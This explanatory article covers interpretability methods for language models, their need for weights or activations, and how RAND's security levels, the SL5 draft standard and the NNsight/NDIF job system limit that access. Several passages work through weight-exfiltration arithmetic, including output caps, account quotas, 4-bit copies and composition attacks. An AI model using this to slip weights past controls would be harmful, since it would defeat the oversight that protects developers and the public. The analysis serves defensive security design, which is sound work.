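# Interpretability from model weights: the methods, and the access to weights each one needs

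## What does it mean to study a model through its weights?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its answers, using the network's internal parts as evidence. A language model consists of a fairly short program that its developers write and a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training sets. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts text well. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers do not need to understand the mechanisms that training produces, and almost never do.

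Most testers of language models type in questions and grade the replies. Interpretability researchers examine the weights, or record the numbers that the model computes while producing a reply. Four families of methods do this. Circuit analysis traces a computation through the model's parts and the connections between them. Spectral analysis breaks a weight matrix into directions that it amplifies by different amounts. A third family compares checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save at different points in training. The fourth trains sparse dictionaries, which sort the numbers inside a running model into recognisable items such as a topic or a grammatical role.

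A chatbot's users receive none of this material, and many developers keep the weights of their most capable models secret. RAND (2024) explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* that weights are the product of the computing power, data and research that went into training, and that anyone who stole them could run the model without restrictions or monitoring. Anthropic argued in a July 2026 statement on open-weights models that guardrails are very hard to apply to released weights and that nobody can withdraw the weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) add in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that access to weights can reveal some of the algorithmic innovations used to produce them. RAND also observes that most uses of a model do not require flexible read access to the full weights. Interpretability is the obvious exception, although how much access it needs depends on the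 method.

### Weights, activations and outputs

A toy model has four weights, arranged in a matrix whose rows are (1, 2) and (2, 1). Its input is a pair of numbers. If the input is (3, 1), multiplying the matrix by this vector gives 1×3 + 2×1 = 5 and 2×3 + 1×1 = 7. The results are scores for two possible next words, and the model prints the word with the higher score, which here is the second. If the input is (1, 3), the scores are 7 and 5, and the model prints the first word.

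The weights here are the four numbers in the matrix, which stay the same for every input. The pairs (5, 7) and (7, 5) are activations, which the model computes afresh for each input and normally throws away. The output is the printed word. Someone who sees only outputs learns which score was higher, but not by how much. To learn that, they would have to run the weights and save the activations. Activations are therefore hard to classify under any rule about access, because they are neither weights nor outputs, yet only someone running the weights can record them.

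A real network chains many matrices together and puts a simple nonlinear function between them, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero (a ReLU). Without such functions, the chain would collapse into a single matrix. When the function sets a number to zero, a weight that feeds that number does nothing on that input, though it may matter a great deal on the next. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) builds a method on the observation that a network appears not to use all its parameters at once on any particular input. So although the weights contain everything the model can do, working out which of them matter for a given sentence usually takes activations as well.

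### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and an embedding matrix turns each token into a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the next steps in terms that much later work has adopted. Each token has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to the stream by adding its result back in. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. An unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the next token.

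Because the layers' contributions are added together, they can be analyzed separately. A researcher can multiply one layer's output matrix by a later layer's input matrix to measure how strongly the later layer responds to what the earlier one added, without running any text through the model.

Two kinds of layer alternate. Attention layers move information between tokens. Each has several heads that run in parallel, and each head uses four matrices. The query matrix turns the current token's vector into a query, and the key matrix turns the vector of each token in view into a key. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and the scores determine how much weight the head places on each of those tokens. The value matrix extracts the information the head copies from those tokens, and the output matrix writes it into the current token's stream.

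A feed-forward layer processes each token separately. One matrix expands the token's vector into a much wider one, a nonlinear function acts on the wide vector, and another matrix shrinks the result back to the width of the stream. The entries of the wide vector are the layer's neurons.

### How large the pieces are

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its open-weight models, describes a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers, 64 attention heads per layer and a feed-forward width of 28,672. The model's width is 8,192, meaning that its residual stream holds 8,192 numbers per token. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the parameters take up 140 GB. Rounding each weight to 4 bits, a common way to make models cheaper to run, reduces that to 35 GB.

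Each head works with vectors of 128 numbers, according to *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026). The query matrices of a layer's 64 heads, laid side by side, form an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix (64 × 128 = 8,192). It has 67 million weights and takes up 134 MB at 16 bits per weight. The key and value matrices are smaller because eight heads share each set in this model. The sizes below are calculated by multiplying the published dimensions.

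| Part of the model | Dimensions | Size at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 70 billion | 140 GB |
| One feed-forward matrix | 8,192 × 28,672 | 470 MB |
| One layer's query matrix, all heads | 8,192 × 8,192 | 134 MB |
| One layer's key matrix | 8,192 × 1,024 | 17 MB |
| One head's query matrix | 8,192 × 128 | 2.1 MB |
| Residual stream, one token at one layer | 8,192 | 16 kB |

Activations take up more storage than this table suggests, because they accumulate with every token. Saving the stream after each of the 80 layers takes 1.3 MB per token, so the raw activations for about 107,000 tokens (roughly 80,000 words of English, or one novel) take up as much space as the model's weights.

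### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

The simplest way to interpret a network is to record what each neuron responds to, and this occasionally works. But in language models a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers have largely moved from neurons to features. A feature is a direction in activation space that represents something recognisable. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present.

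That definition is less precise than it sounds. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions of a feature and were not confident in any of them. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which allows arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second requires that humans understand the feature, which excludes anything a model may have found that people have not. They used the third, which defines a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, and admitted that it is slightly circular.

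The same paper gives the standard demonstration of superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions to hold them. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features with two numbers and then recover them. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features stored in superposition interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each of its neighbours, which the network either filters out or leaves as error in its output. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are sparse,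 because sparse features seldom occur together and so seldom interfere.

The same trick would clearly be useful in large models. In the 70-billion-parameter example, some 2.3 million feed-forward neurons communicate through a stream of 8,192 numbers. It is less certain that real models store their features just as the toy model does. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which applies the idea to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, describes superposition as useful in practice but still not very well tested, and finds it plausible that some features occupy several dimensions rather than a single direction.

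A circuit is a set of model parts, together with the connections between them, that carries out one behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats circuits as causal subgraphs of the model's computation. A part may be active whenever a behaviour occurs and still contribute nothing to it, so researchers usually test for a causal role by ablation. They remove or shrink the part, run the model again and see whether the behaviour changes. Removing a part can push the model into a state that no real input would produce, and its behaviour there may be a poor guide to how it normally works. The textbook lists this weakness among the field's main limitations.

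Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into pieces that add up to it. Each piece measures how much of the input lies along one direction, multiplies that amount by a number called the singular value, and writes the result along an output direction. The four-weight matrix above has two pieces. The first, with singular value 3, maps (1, 1) to (3, 3). The second, with singular value 1, maps (1, −1) to (−1, 1). The input (3, 1) is the sum of (2, 2) and (1, −1), so the pieces contribute (6, 6) and (−1, 1), which add up to the (5, 7) computed earlier.

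Ablating the weaker piece changes the scores to (6, 6), a tie. The stronger piece gives the two words equal scores on every input, so the weaker piece alone determines which word the model prints. A singular value measures how much a matrix amplifies a direction, which can be a poor guide to how much that direction matters to behaviour. Arithmetic on paper is enough to notice this in a model with four weights, but in one with 80 layers, somebody has to run the model.

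A sparse dictionary is a small network trained on a model's activations. It learns a long list of directions, usually many more than the activation has dimensions, and is trained to rebuild each activation from only a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction matches one feature, which would undo the superposition. The common type is the sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the activation it receives. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, and a crosscoder handles the activations of several layers or several models together. Training any of these requires a large number of recorded activations.

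### What each family of methods touches

Spectral analysis reads weights and nothing else. Once someone has the matrix, the decomposition is pure arithmetic.

Some circuit analysis also uses only the weights. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) studied the first attention layer of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model with public weights, without running the model. They found, for instance, that one head makes the fragment "tarian" attend to an earlier "Liber", a step in reassembling "Libertarian". This kind of analysis is easier in the first layer because its input comes straight from the embedding matrices, which are themselves weights, while the input to deeper layers depends on what earlier layers have computed from the text.

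Other circuit work needs both kinds of access. Parameter decomposition splits the weight matrices into simple pieces, and Bushnaq and colleagues choose those pieces by running the model on text and checking which of them they can ablate without changing its output. A researcher can compare checkpoints from the weights alone, by subtracting one set from another, or can run both models on the same text and compare their activations.

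Sparse dictionaries depend on activations throughout. Sharkey and colleagues consider this a limitation in principle as well as in practice, because activations interact with a network's mechanisms but are not the mechanisms themselves. A dictionary may show that a model represents a certain topic at a certain layer without showing how the weights computed that representation. Their point is sound, but weights are not the better evidence for every purpose. Someone who wants to know whether a model represents that it is being tested may not need to know how the weights computed that representation.

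If a developer will not let a researcher copy the weights, the researcher first needs to know whether each method reads weights, activations or both.

Methods also differ in the size of their output. A list of the 8,192 singular values of a query matrix takes 16 kB, about one eight-thousandth of the size of the matrix itself. If the researcher also wants the input and output directions, the result is roughly twice the size of the matrix and contains enough to rebuild it. A system that caps how many bytes may leave could release the singular values but would have to refuse the directions.

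The last is how many times the researcher must look at results to decide the next step. A program that computes the singular values of every matrix in the model can be written in full before anyone has seen the weights, so one submitted job is enough. Reverse engineering tends to take repeated rounds. Sharkey and colleagues describe it as a cycle in which researchers break the network into parts, guess what each part does and test the guess. If the test fails, they revise the guess or the choice of parts. Someone who ablates a head and finds that the behaviour survives has to decide where to look next, and could not have written that decision into the job beforehand.

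## How can researchers work on weights they are not allowed to copy?

*Structured access* (2022), an early proposal for controlled use of AI models through the cloud, suggested that a researcher could upload a tool that automates an interpretability analysis. The developer would then run it on the model and send back the results. As an alternative, the paper suggested giving approved researchers deeper access, on the condition that they share nothing that would help someone rebuild the model.

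Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also recommends restricting the connection, so that applications reach a model through a "narrow API", which accepts only a short, fixed list of requests. It also recommends defending that interface against theft, because an attacker can recover some information about the weights even from ordinary queries. RAND's 2024 report is much more specific about what researchers may do and how much data they may take away.

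### Three permitted interfaces

RAND grades the security of model weights on five levels. Level 1 requires basic measures, such as encrypting the weights and logging who opens them. A Level 5 system could plausibly thwart most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states. At Level 2, a researcher may still copy the weights to another server inside the company if the copy meets the same security requirements. At Level 3, such copying is no longer allowed, and even authorized staff can't read the weights directly. They must work through one of three kinds of interface, labelled A, B and C.

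Interface A offers only functions that the security team has reviewed and judged hard to abuse. For ordinary use, such a function accepts text and returns the next token or the scores behind it. For fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, trusted researchers get two functions. One accepts embedding vectors and returns the results of the final layer. The other accepts gradients for the final layer and returns gradients for the inputs. (A gradient measures how much a result would change if each number feeding into it changed slightly.)

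These examples expose nothing between the first layer and the last. A researcher who wanted the singular values of a matrix, or the activations at layer 40, would have to ask the security team to certify a new function. The team would have to rule out indirect ways of copying the weights as well as direct ones. RAND points out that someone could copy the whole model by repeatedly calling a function that returns the single weight at a given position. Researchers could also extract the weights if they could supply their own loss function (the formula that scores a model's errors during training) and see the score it returned.

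Interface B lets authorized users run any code on a server that holds the weights, but limits the total output. In RAND's example, the server has one connection that only accepts uploads of code and data, and another that returns results at no more than 400 KB an hour. Some frontier models already take up 1 TB or more, so stealing one over a slow enough connection would take many years.

Interface C is an isolated room. Engineers work there on a computer or network with no outside connections, where they can run arbitrary code and look at as much output as they want. Guards keep storage devices from entering or leaving. The only data that should get out is what people remember or write on paper. RAND considers this promising for the most flexible work, but warns that it costs more and is harder to scale. It may also become harder to be sure that nobody is carrying a digital device.

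RAND would also limit how many people have each kind of access, allowing up to 100 to run arbitrary code behind an output limit, 50 to work in an isolated network, and 20 to copy the weights.

RAND notes that popular interpretability software satisfies none of the three interfaces, because it provides full access to the weights. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes several such tools, including the widely used TransformerLens library. All of them run experiments on computers that the researcher controls, so the researcher has to hold a copy of the model. The difficulty is where the software runs rather than what it computes, so the same library could run on interface B's server, as long as its results fitted within the output limit, or in interface C's room, which has no output limit.

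### Checking the example numbers

RAND suggests limiting output to, for example, less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year. A connection running constantly at 400 KB an hour would release 3.5 GB a year, which is 0.35 percent of a 1 TB model but 2.5 percent of the 140 GB Llama model. This rate stays under the 1 percent limit only for models larger than about 350 GB.

A rate of 400 KB an hour is about 890 bits per second. RAND estimates that a person can read at most about 100 bits per second, so the connection could carry roughly nine times what one researcher can read.

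The example also includes a quota of 1 GB a month for each approved researcher and a hard limit on the number of accounts, such as 50. These figures are hard to reconcile with the others. Sending 1 GB at 400 KB an hour would take 104 days, so researchers would need a faster connection to use their full quota each month. One researcher using the full quota would receive 12 GB a year, equal to 1.2 percent of the size of a 1 TB model, which already exceeds the suggested limit. Fifty researchers would receive 600 GB a year, or 60 percent of the model's size.

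RAND argues that even if several researchers used their whole quotas to steal weights, the time required would make the theft less feasible or less useful. This is convincing for one researcher, who would need 83 years to send out 1 TB. It is less convincing for fifty accounts, which together would need 20 months. That case is extreme, but a single attacker could bring it about by taking over many accounts.

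A thief also needs to copy less data than the model takes up in memory. RAND advises security teams to assume that a thief would copy only 4 bits of each weight, because models still perform decently at that precision. If the 1 TB model uses 16 bits per weight, the 4-bit copy is 250 GB, and fifty accounts could send it out in five months.

Many models are also mixtures of experts, made up of many sub-networks, only a few of which are used for each token. Stealing a quarter of such a model might provide dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore recommends a large safety margin, treating the effective size of the weights as at most a tenth of their size in memory. Our 1 TB model then counts as 100 GB, which fifty accounts could send out in two months.

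If fifty researchers had to share a limit of 1 percent of 1 TB, each would get about 17 MB a month instead of 1 GB. That would still be about twice as much as a researcher could read, provided the software encoded its results efficiently. Someone who read at 100 bits per second for eight hours a day, 22 days a month, would take in about 8 MB.

A 17 MB limit would be far too small for results that another program has to process. The Llama model's residual stream takes up 1.3 MB per token, so 17 MB covers about a dozen tokens, and even a gigabyte covers only about 760, or 570 words. A researcher who wanted to train a sparse dictionary would have to do it on the protected server.

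The experts whom RAND consulted disagreed sharply about output limits. Some considered them an extremely useful way to prevent theft that would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and impossible to introduce without severely harming that work. Based on the arithmetic, both groups could be right about the effect on legitimate work, but for different kinds of research. A limit has little effect when researchers do all their computing on the protected server and read the results, but it greatly hinders those who are used to downloading activations and analyzing them on their own machines.

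Whether output limits work depends on how much of a model a thief needs. RAND doubts that 1 percent of the weights would be useful to anyone, but says this may change. If much smaller models became dangerous, limiting output might no longer work, because a thief could copy a small model over even a slow connection.

### What stricter security would change

At Level 4, RAND moves the output limit into hardware, for example by using cables with limited bandwidth. It also extends the limit from the interfaces that depend on it, as at Level 3, to every continuous connection between the protected system and the outside world. RAND suggests a cap of 5 percent of the size of the weights per year, but wants more research before anyone settles on a figure. For a 1 TB model, that is 50 GB a year, or about 12,700 bits per second. Interpretability results would have to share that allowance with anything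 else the system sends out, including the model's replies to users.

Level 4 also restricts what code can do. Specialized hardware handles all traffic with the outside and accepts only simple requests for inference (running the model to get an answer) and, if necessary, for training. Where the technology is available, the weights are decrypted only inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the rest of the computer cannot read. RAND specifies that this environment should run only signed code audited in advance, and that the code should output only the model's response. Taken literally, the output rule forbids returning even a list of singular values.

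One of RAND's two options for storing weights at Level 5 is a special hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses secret data without releasing it. The module would support only inference and fine-tuning, which would exclude most interpretability research. RAND knows of no existing device of this kind.

The other is a completely isolated network, where RAND expects model training and some types of interpretability research to happen. No more than 50 GB a month may leave it by any route. Several people must review and approve each removal of information, and the storage device used must have a capacity of at most 1% of the size of the full weights. Apart from connections that production absolutely requires, all work happens on site, and nobody works alone.

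The table compares these limits for a 1 TB model. The last column applies the tenfold safety margin, but keeps the limits themselves unchanged.

| Limit | Output per year | Time to send 1 TB | Time to send 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3: 1 percent a year | 10 GB | 100 years | 10 years |
| Level 3: 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 285 years | 29 years |
| Level 3: one researcher's quota | 12 GB | 83 years | 8 years |
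| Level 3: fifty quotas | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months |
| Level 4: 5 percent a year | 50 GB | 20 years | 2 years |
| Level 5: 50 GB a month | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months |

Oddly, the Level 5 limit is fifty times the Level 3 quota. But it applies to transfers that people have approved, which RAND expects to be rare. Level 5 also includes all the lower levels' controls, so the 5 percent cap still applies to continuous connections.

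### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group that works with AI companies, security specialists and data-centre operators to make Level 5 achievable. It acknowledges in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice falls short of that level. In March 2026 it published a first draft of requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (version 0.1), which Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect to revise substantially. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, so that companies could reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029 if they chose to.

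The draft places all work on the most sensitive models inside a network with no outside connections. Smaller zones within that network, called Weight Enclaves, hold the weights. Thiergart and colleagues list mechanistic interpretability, along with training, fine-tuning and inference, among the activities that need direct access to weights and therefore belong in an enclave.

The 2026 draft allows code to run in an enclave only after it has been tested and cryptographically signed, and it prohibits interactive coding environments there. A researcher could not open a notebook, look at a matrix and type the next command, so interpretability research would consist largely of submitted jobs. RAND's Level 5 takes nearly the opposite approach. It brings researchers to an isolated network on site and restricts what they can take out.

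Researchers could still do some back-and-forth work under the prohibition. Thiergart and colleagues allow requests to cross the enclave's boundary through an API. The security team could sign a general-purpose tool that, for example, accepts the number of an attention head, removes that head and reports how the model's answers change. A researcher could call it repeatedly, choosing each head based on the last result. New code would still need testing and a signature. If that took a day for each program, an investigation that needed twenty new programs in sequence would involve twenty days of waiting. The draft permits rapid prototyping on less sensitive models outside the enclaves, so researchers could find most of their bugs there first.

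Hardware also limits how much data can leave the enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues leave the exact threshold open, because it depends on the model's size and the likely attackers. They recommend processing results inside the enclave before sending them out, for instance by aggregating them or extracting only the necessary information. The output limit relies on the weights being much larger than the outputs people need, and the draft calls for other controls where they aren't.

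A harder problem is what the draft calls a composition attack, in which someone combines permitted operations to extract data that none of them would reveal alone. Thiergart and colleagues suggest two defences. The processor's built-in software could check that operations run only in an approved order, or engineers could fuse several operations into a single program and verify that it leaks nothing. Both work best when the same computation runs repeatedly, as in serving a model to customers. Interpretability researchers constantly change what they compute, and the draft lists as an open question whether such checks are feasible for interpretability.

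### A working job system

Researchers can already run interpretability experiments on a remote system, although the weights on it are not secret. They write the experiments with a software library called NNsight, and a service called the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs them on large models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built both tools because many research groups lacked the hardware or engineering skill to run such models themselves. Of the 184 interpretability papers they examined, 60.6 percent of those published since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores 25 percent. Much more capable open-weight models existed at the time.

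NNsight separates the experiment from the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues start by describing a model's computation as a graph with two kinds of node. Variable nodes are values, such as the activations leaving a layer, and apply nodes are operations, such as the layer itself. Edges always link a value to an operation or an operation to a value. The researcher's experiment is a second, smaller graph of the same form, called an intervention graph. Two sets of edges attach it to the model:

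- A getter carries a value from the model into one of the researcher's operations.
- A setter carries a value that the researcher has computed back into one of the model's operations.

The combined graph must not contain loops. For example, an experiment cannot use the output of layer 20 to change layer 10 in the same pass, because the output of layer 20 depends on layer 10.

One of the paper's examples uses a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and the prompt "The truth is the". The researcher sets the activations of three neurons in one feed-forward layer to 10 at the last token. This reverses the meaning of the model's answer, for example from "truth" to "lie". The intervention takes three lines of NNsight code and appears in the intervention graph as a setter that writes the three values and an instruction to save the model's output.

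NNsight, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe it, uses deferred execution: it records the researcher's operations to run later and assembles them into a graph when the block of code ends. It can then run the graph locally or convert it to a text file and send it to NDIF. NDIF splits very large models across several machines, inserts the researcher's operations at the right points and runs the computation. It returns only the values the researcher marked for saving. Before submitting the job, the researcher can check locally that all the matrix dimensions match, which catches many errors without using the large model.

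NNsight supports all 217 basic operations on arrays of numbers in PyTorch, the programming library that most AI researchers use. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues report that researchers can compute gradients, replace the attention mechanism, update weights and run training loops. Researchers can also write anything in NNsight that they could write with PyTorch's own tools for intercepting a model's computation.

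Users can also read the parameters, at least as a copy. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues explain that users cannot touch the shared model's parameters directly and work with a copy instead, and their project page lists model parameters among the things NNsight gives access to. A copy stops one researcher's changes from spoiling another's experiment, but it contains the same numbers as the original. Letting users see those numbers does no harm on NDIF, where every user already needs the model provider's authorization.

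The design's main advantage is that many people can share one loaded model. The paper contrasts it with Garçon, Anthropic's internal system for inspecting large models. Because Garçon lets researchers attach arbitrary code, sharing a model would be unsafe, so each user needs a separate copy, which is expensive.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured performance with activation patching, a standard experiment that replaces an activation from one input with the corresponding activation from another to see whether the model's answer changes. They first compared NNsight with three other libraries on the same local hardware, using a batch of 32 sentences. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, NNsight took 0.335 seconds and the others took 0.332 to 0.352 seconds, so describing the experiment as a graph added essentially no time.

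They then compared running the experiment on their own high-performance machine with sending it to NDIF, using a family of models with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. On their own machine, loading time grew almost in proportion to the model's size. NDIF avoids this delay by keeping its models loaded. Communicating with NDIF added roughly the same delay to each experiment, whatever the model's size. Remote execution was faster for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

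Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' comparison of NDIF with Petals is the most relevant to protected weights. Petals splits a model across many contributors' computers, and a researcher who wants to change an activation has to download it, edit it and send it back. In the comparison, the two systems performed similarly when they simply ran a model, but NDIF was much faster for interventions. NDIF makes the change on the server and can return a single score instead of the activations. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues chose this design for speed, but a system with an output limit would need it for security.

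The service was running in April 2026, when NDIF's *The Fabric* page advertised free remote access to large models for research. Northeastern University developed it with the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, the service uses the centre's DeltaAI cluster and resources from NAIRR, a US programme that gives researchers computing power.

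The software has changed since the paper. According to its documentation, version 0.6.2 of NDIF's *nnsight* library defers execution differently. It captures the researcher's code and runs it in a separate thread alongside the model. Whenever the code needs a layer's output, the thread waits until the model has computed it. The code then receives the actual numbers, so a job can choose its next step based on them. The library can also group several runs into one session and pass results from one to the next. This lets a single job do some of the work that would otherwise take several rounds, as long as the researcher can anticipate the choices. The change may also make jobs harder to vet, since a security team would have to review general Python code instead of a graph of known operations.

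Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that their system gives no access to proprietary models such as GPT-4 or Claude. They believe companies could adopt it while keeping their parameters secret, and encourage them to do so. A company would first have to withdraw the copy of the parameters and limit the size of the results that users can save. It would also have to guard against composition attacks, and an attacker would have many options in a system that lets users combine 217 operations freely.

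## Can a model's circuits be read from its weights alone?

A data-free analysis, which uses a model's weights without running the model on text, would be among the easiest to submit as a job to a protected system. Attention heads are the most promising place to try it because a head mostly multiplies its inputs by fixed matrices.

### What a head's matrices mean when multiplied together

A head has four matrices, but Elhage, Nanda and colleagues showed in their 2021 framework that they work in pairs. Write x for the current token's vector in the residual stream and y for an earlier token's vector. The query is W_Q x and the key is W_K y. Their dot product is the attention score:

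score = (W_Q x)ᵀ(W_K y) = xᵀ(W_QᵀW_K) y

The product W_QᵀW_K is the query-key matrix, W_QK. It gives the attention score for any pair of directions, one in the current token's vector and one in the earlier token's. The scores depend only on this product, so rotating the queries and keys together doesn't change them. The individual numbers in a GPT-2 query therefore have no meaning of their own.

The value and output matrices combine in the same way. If the head places all its attention on y, it adds W_O W_V y to the current token's stream, where the product W_O W_V is the output-value matrix, W_OV. The query-key circuit determines which tokens a head attends to, and the output-value circuit determines what it copies from them.

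In the first layer, multiplying W_QK by the embeddings on both sides gives a table of scores for how strongly each token in the vocabulary attends to every other token. Kamoda and colleagues could therefore find the link between "Liber" and "tarian" in GPT-2 without running the model. But the table doesn't show how a head will divide its attention in a given text, because the head turns its scores into shares that add up to one. A token with a high score, such as "Liber", can still receive little attention if another token in view scores higher.

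### Measuring whether one head feeds another

Deeper heads read a stream that earlier heads have changed. To find out which heads work together, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues multiplied an earlier head's output-value matrix W by a later head's matrix W′ and measured the size of the product. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) call the result the composition score in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*:

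composition score = ‖W′W‖ / (‖W′‖ × ‖W‖)

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. W′ depends on which effect of the earlier head is being tested. It is the transpose of the later head's W_QK for the effect on what the later head looks for, W_QK itself for the effect on which tokens the later head finds, and the later head's W_OV for the effect on what the later head copies.

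In a toy example, each token's vector in the residual stream has three entries, which represent "this token is *Mr*", "the previous token was *Mr*" and "this token is *Smith*". The text is "Mr Smith met Mr". An earlier head always attends to the preceding token, and the only nonzero entry in its W_OV is a 2 in row 2, column 1. The head therefore doubles the preceding token's first entry and adds the result to the current token's second entry, which changes the vector for "Smith" from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 2, 1).

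A later head has a W_QK whose only nonzero entry is a 3 in row 1, column 2. At the final "Mr", whose vector is (1, 0, 0), the head gives "Smith" a score of 1 × 3 × 2 = 6 and every other token a score of 0. If the head's output-value circuit copies the token it attends to, the model predicts "Smith" again. Heads that continue a repeated sequence this way are called induction heads.

The product W_QK W_OV has a single nonzero entry, a 6 in row 1, column 1. It means that "Mr" attends to tokens that come after "Mr", a rule that neither head implements alone. The composition score is 6 / (3 × 2) = 1, the maximum. If the later head also had a 3 in row 1, column 3, its norm would rise to 4.24 and the score would fall to 0.71. If the later head read only the third entry, the score would be 0.

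### Ignoring the strengths

The composition score gives most weight to the directions that the heads' matrices amplify most. Suppose an earlier head writes along direction p with strength 10 and along direction q with strength 1. If a later head reads p with strength 10 and some unrelated direction with strength 1, the composition score is 100/101, or 0.99, although the heads share only one direction. If the later head instead reads q with strength 10 and p with strength 1, the heads share both directions, but the score is 0.14.

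Yamagiwa and colleagues replace the score with the projection kernel, which ignores strengths. They take one set of perpendicular unit vectors that spans the directions one head can write to, and another that spans the directions the other head can read from. They square the dot product of each vector in the first set with each vector in the second, and add up the results. The total is 1 when the heads in the example share only p and 2 when they share both directions. In GPT-2 small, each head works with 64 directions out of 768, so the kernel runs from 0 to 64. Two random sets of directions average 64²/768, or about 5.3.

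Only experiments can settle whether it is more useful to ignore strengths or count them. In the example, the pair that shares only p passes a much stronger signal, which is a reason to count them. But a weakly amplified direction can still decide the output, as in the four-weight matrix in the introduction.

Yamagiwa and colleagues first tested the projection kernel and the composition score on a two-layer, attention-only model. The projection kernel was high for exactly two pairs of heads, each joining one of the two heads that attend to the previous token with the strongest induction head. The composition score identified only one of these pairs and was noisier elsewhere.

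In 2023, Wang and colleagues labelled the heads in GPT-2 small that help it complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Across all pairs of heads, the projection kernel and the composition score agreed well, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3 percent on either measure, the correlations were only between −0.25 and 0.19. Researchers care mainly about those pairs, so the choice of measure largely determines what they find. The strongest projection kernels were concentrated among heads with roles known from the 2023 work. One linked a head that suppresses the repeated name to a head that copies the other name. In the corresponding diagram of composition scores, 30 of the 46 heads had no known role.

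The projection kernel did better in the comparison, but the head labels used to judge it came from running the model on sentences. Both rankings were computed without data, and nobody could have told which was better without those labels. The kernel also measures only whether two heads can communicate, not whether they do so on real text. Its strongest links between one head's output and another's values mostly involved unlabelled heads, and Yamagiwa and colleagues found these links hard to interpret.

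### Why feed-forward layers resist

Multiplying matrices works for attention because nothing nonlinear comes between them. A feed-forward layer puts a nonlinear function between its two matrices, and ignoring that function can give a wrong answer. Suppose one neuron reads a number x with weight 1, another reads it with weight −1, and both apply a ReLU and write to the output with weight 1. The product of the matrices is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, which suggests that x has no effect, but the layer computes the absolute value of x.

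Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) explain in *Weight-based Decomposition* that such functions create interactions among any number of inputs. The functions also act on each neuron separately, so researchers can't simply rewrite the layer in terms of more meaningful directions, as they can with queries and keys.

Superposition also makes circuits harder to read from weights alone, because a neuron that responds to several unrelated things has weights that mix them together. Describing the layer in terms of features would separate them, but finding the features usually requires the model's activations.

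Even a perfect list of features would leave the problem of interference weights, which are large weights between features that never occur together. In the introduction's pentagon of five features, each feature also registers at 0.31 along its neighbours' directions. Suppose a later neuron responds to feature A with weight 10 and outputs zero unless its input exceeds 5. A's neighbours B and E then each have an apparent weight of 3.1 on that neuron. Neither can activate it alone, but together they reach 6.2. The two weights of 3.1 have no effect if B and E never appear in the same text, and matter a great deal if they often do. How often B and E appear together can't be determined from the weights alone.

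Olah, Turner and Conerly studied interference weights in a 2025 note. These weights affect a method for tracing circuits between features that Ameisen and colleagues applied to production models the same year. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) write in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that the general weights between features are so noisy that, with this method, researchers have to work out each circuit for one prompt at a time.

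### Bilinear layers

The difficulty comes from the nonlinear function, so Pearce and colleagues studied bilinear layers, which don't have one. Many current models use gated layers, which multiply the input by two matrices, apply a nonlinear function to one result, and then multiply the two results together, neuron by neuron. A bilinear layer does the same without the nonlinear function. Each neuron computes (w·x)(v·x), where w and v are its two rows of weights, and this equals xᵀ(wvᵀ)x. The matrix wvᵀ shows how every pair of inputs interacts.

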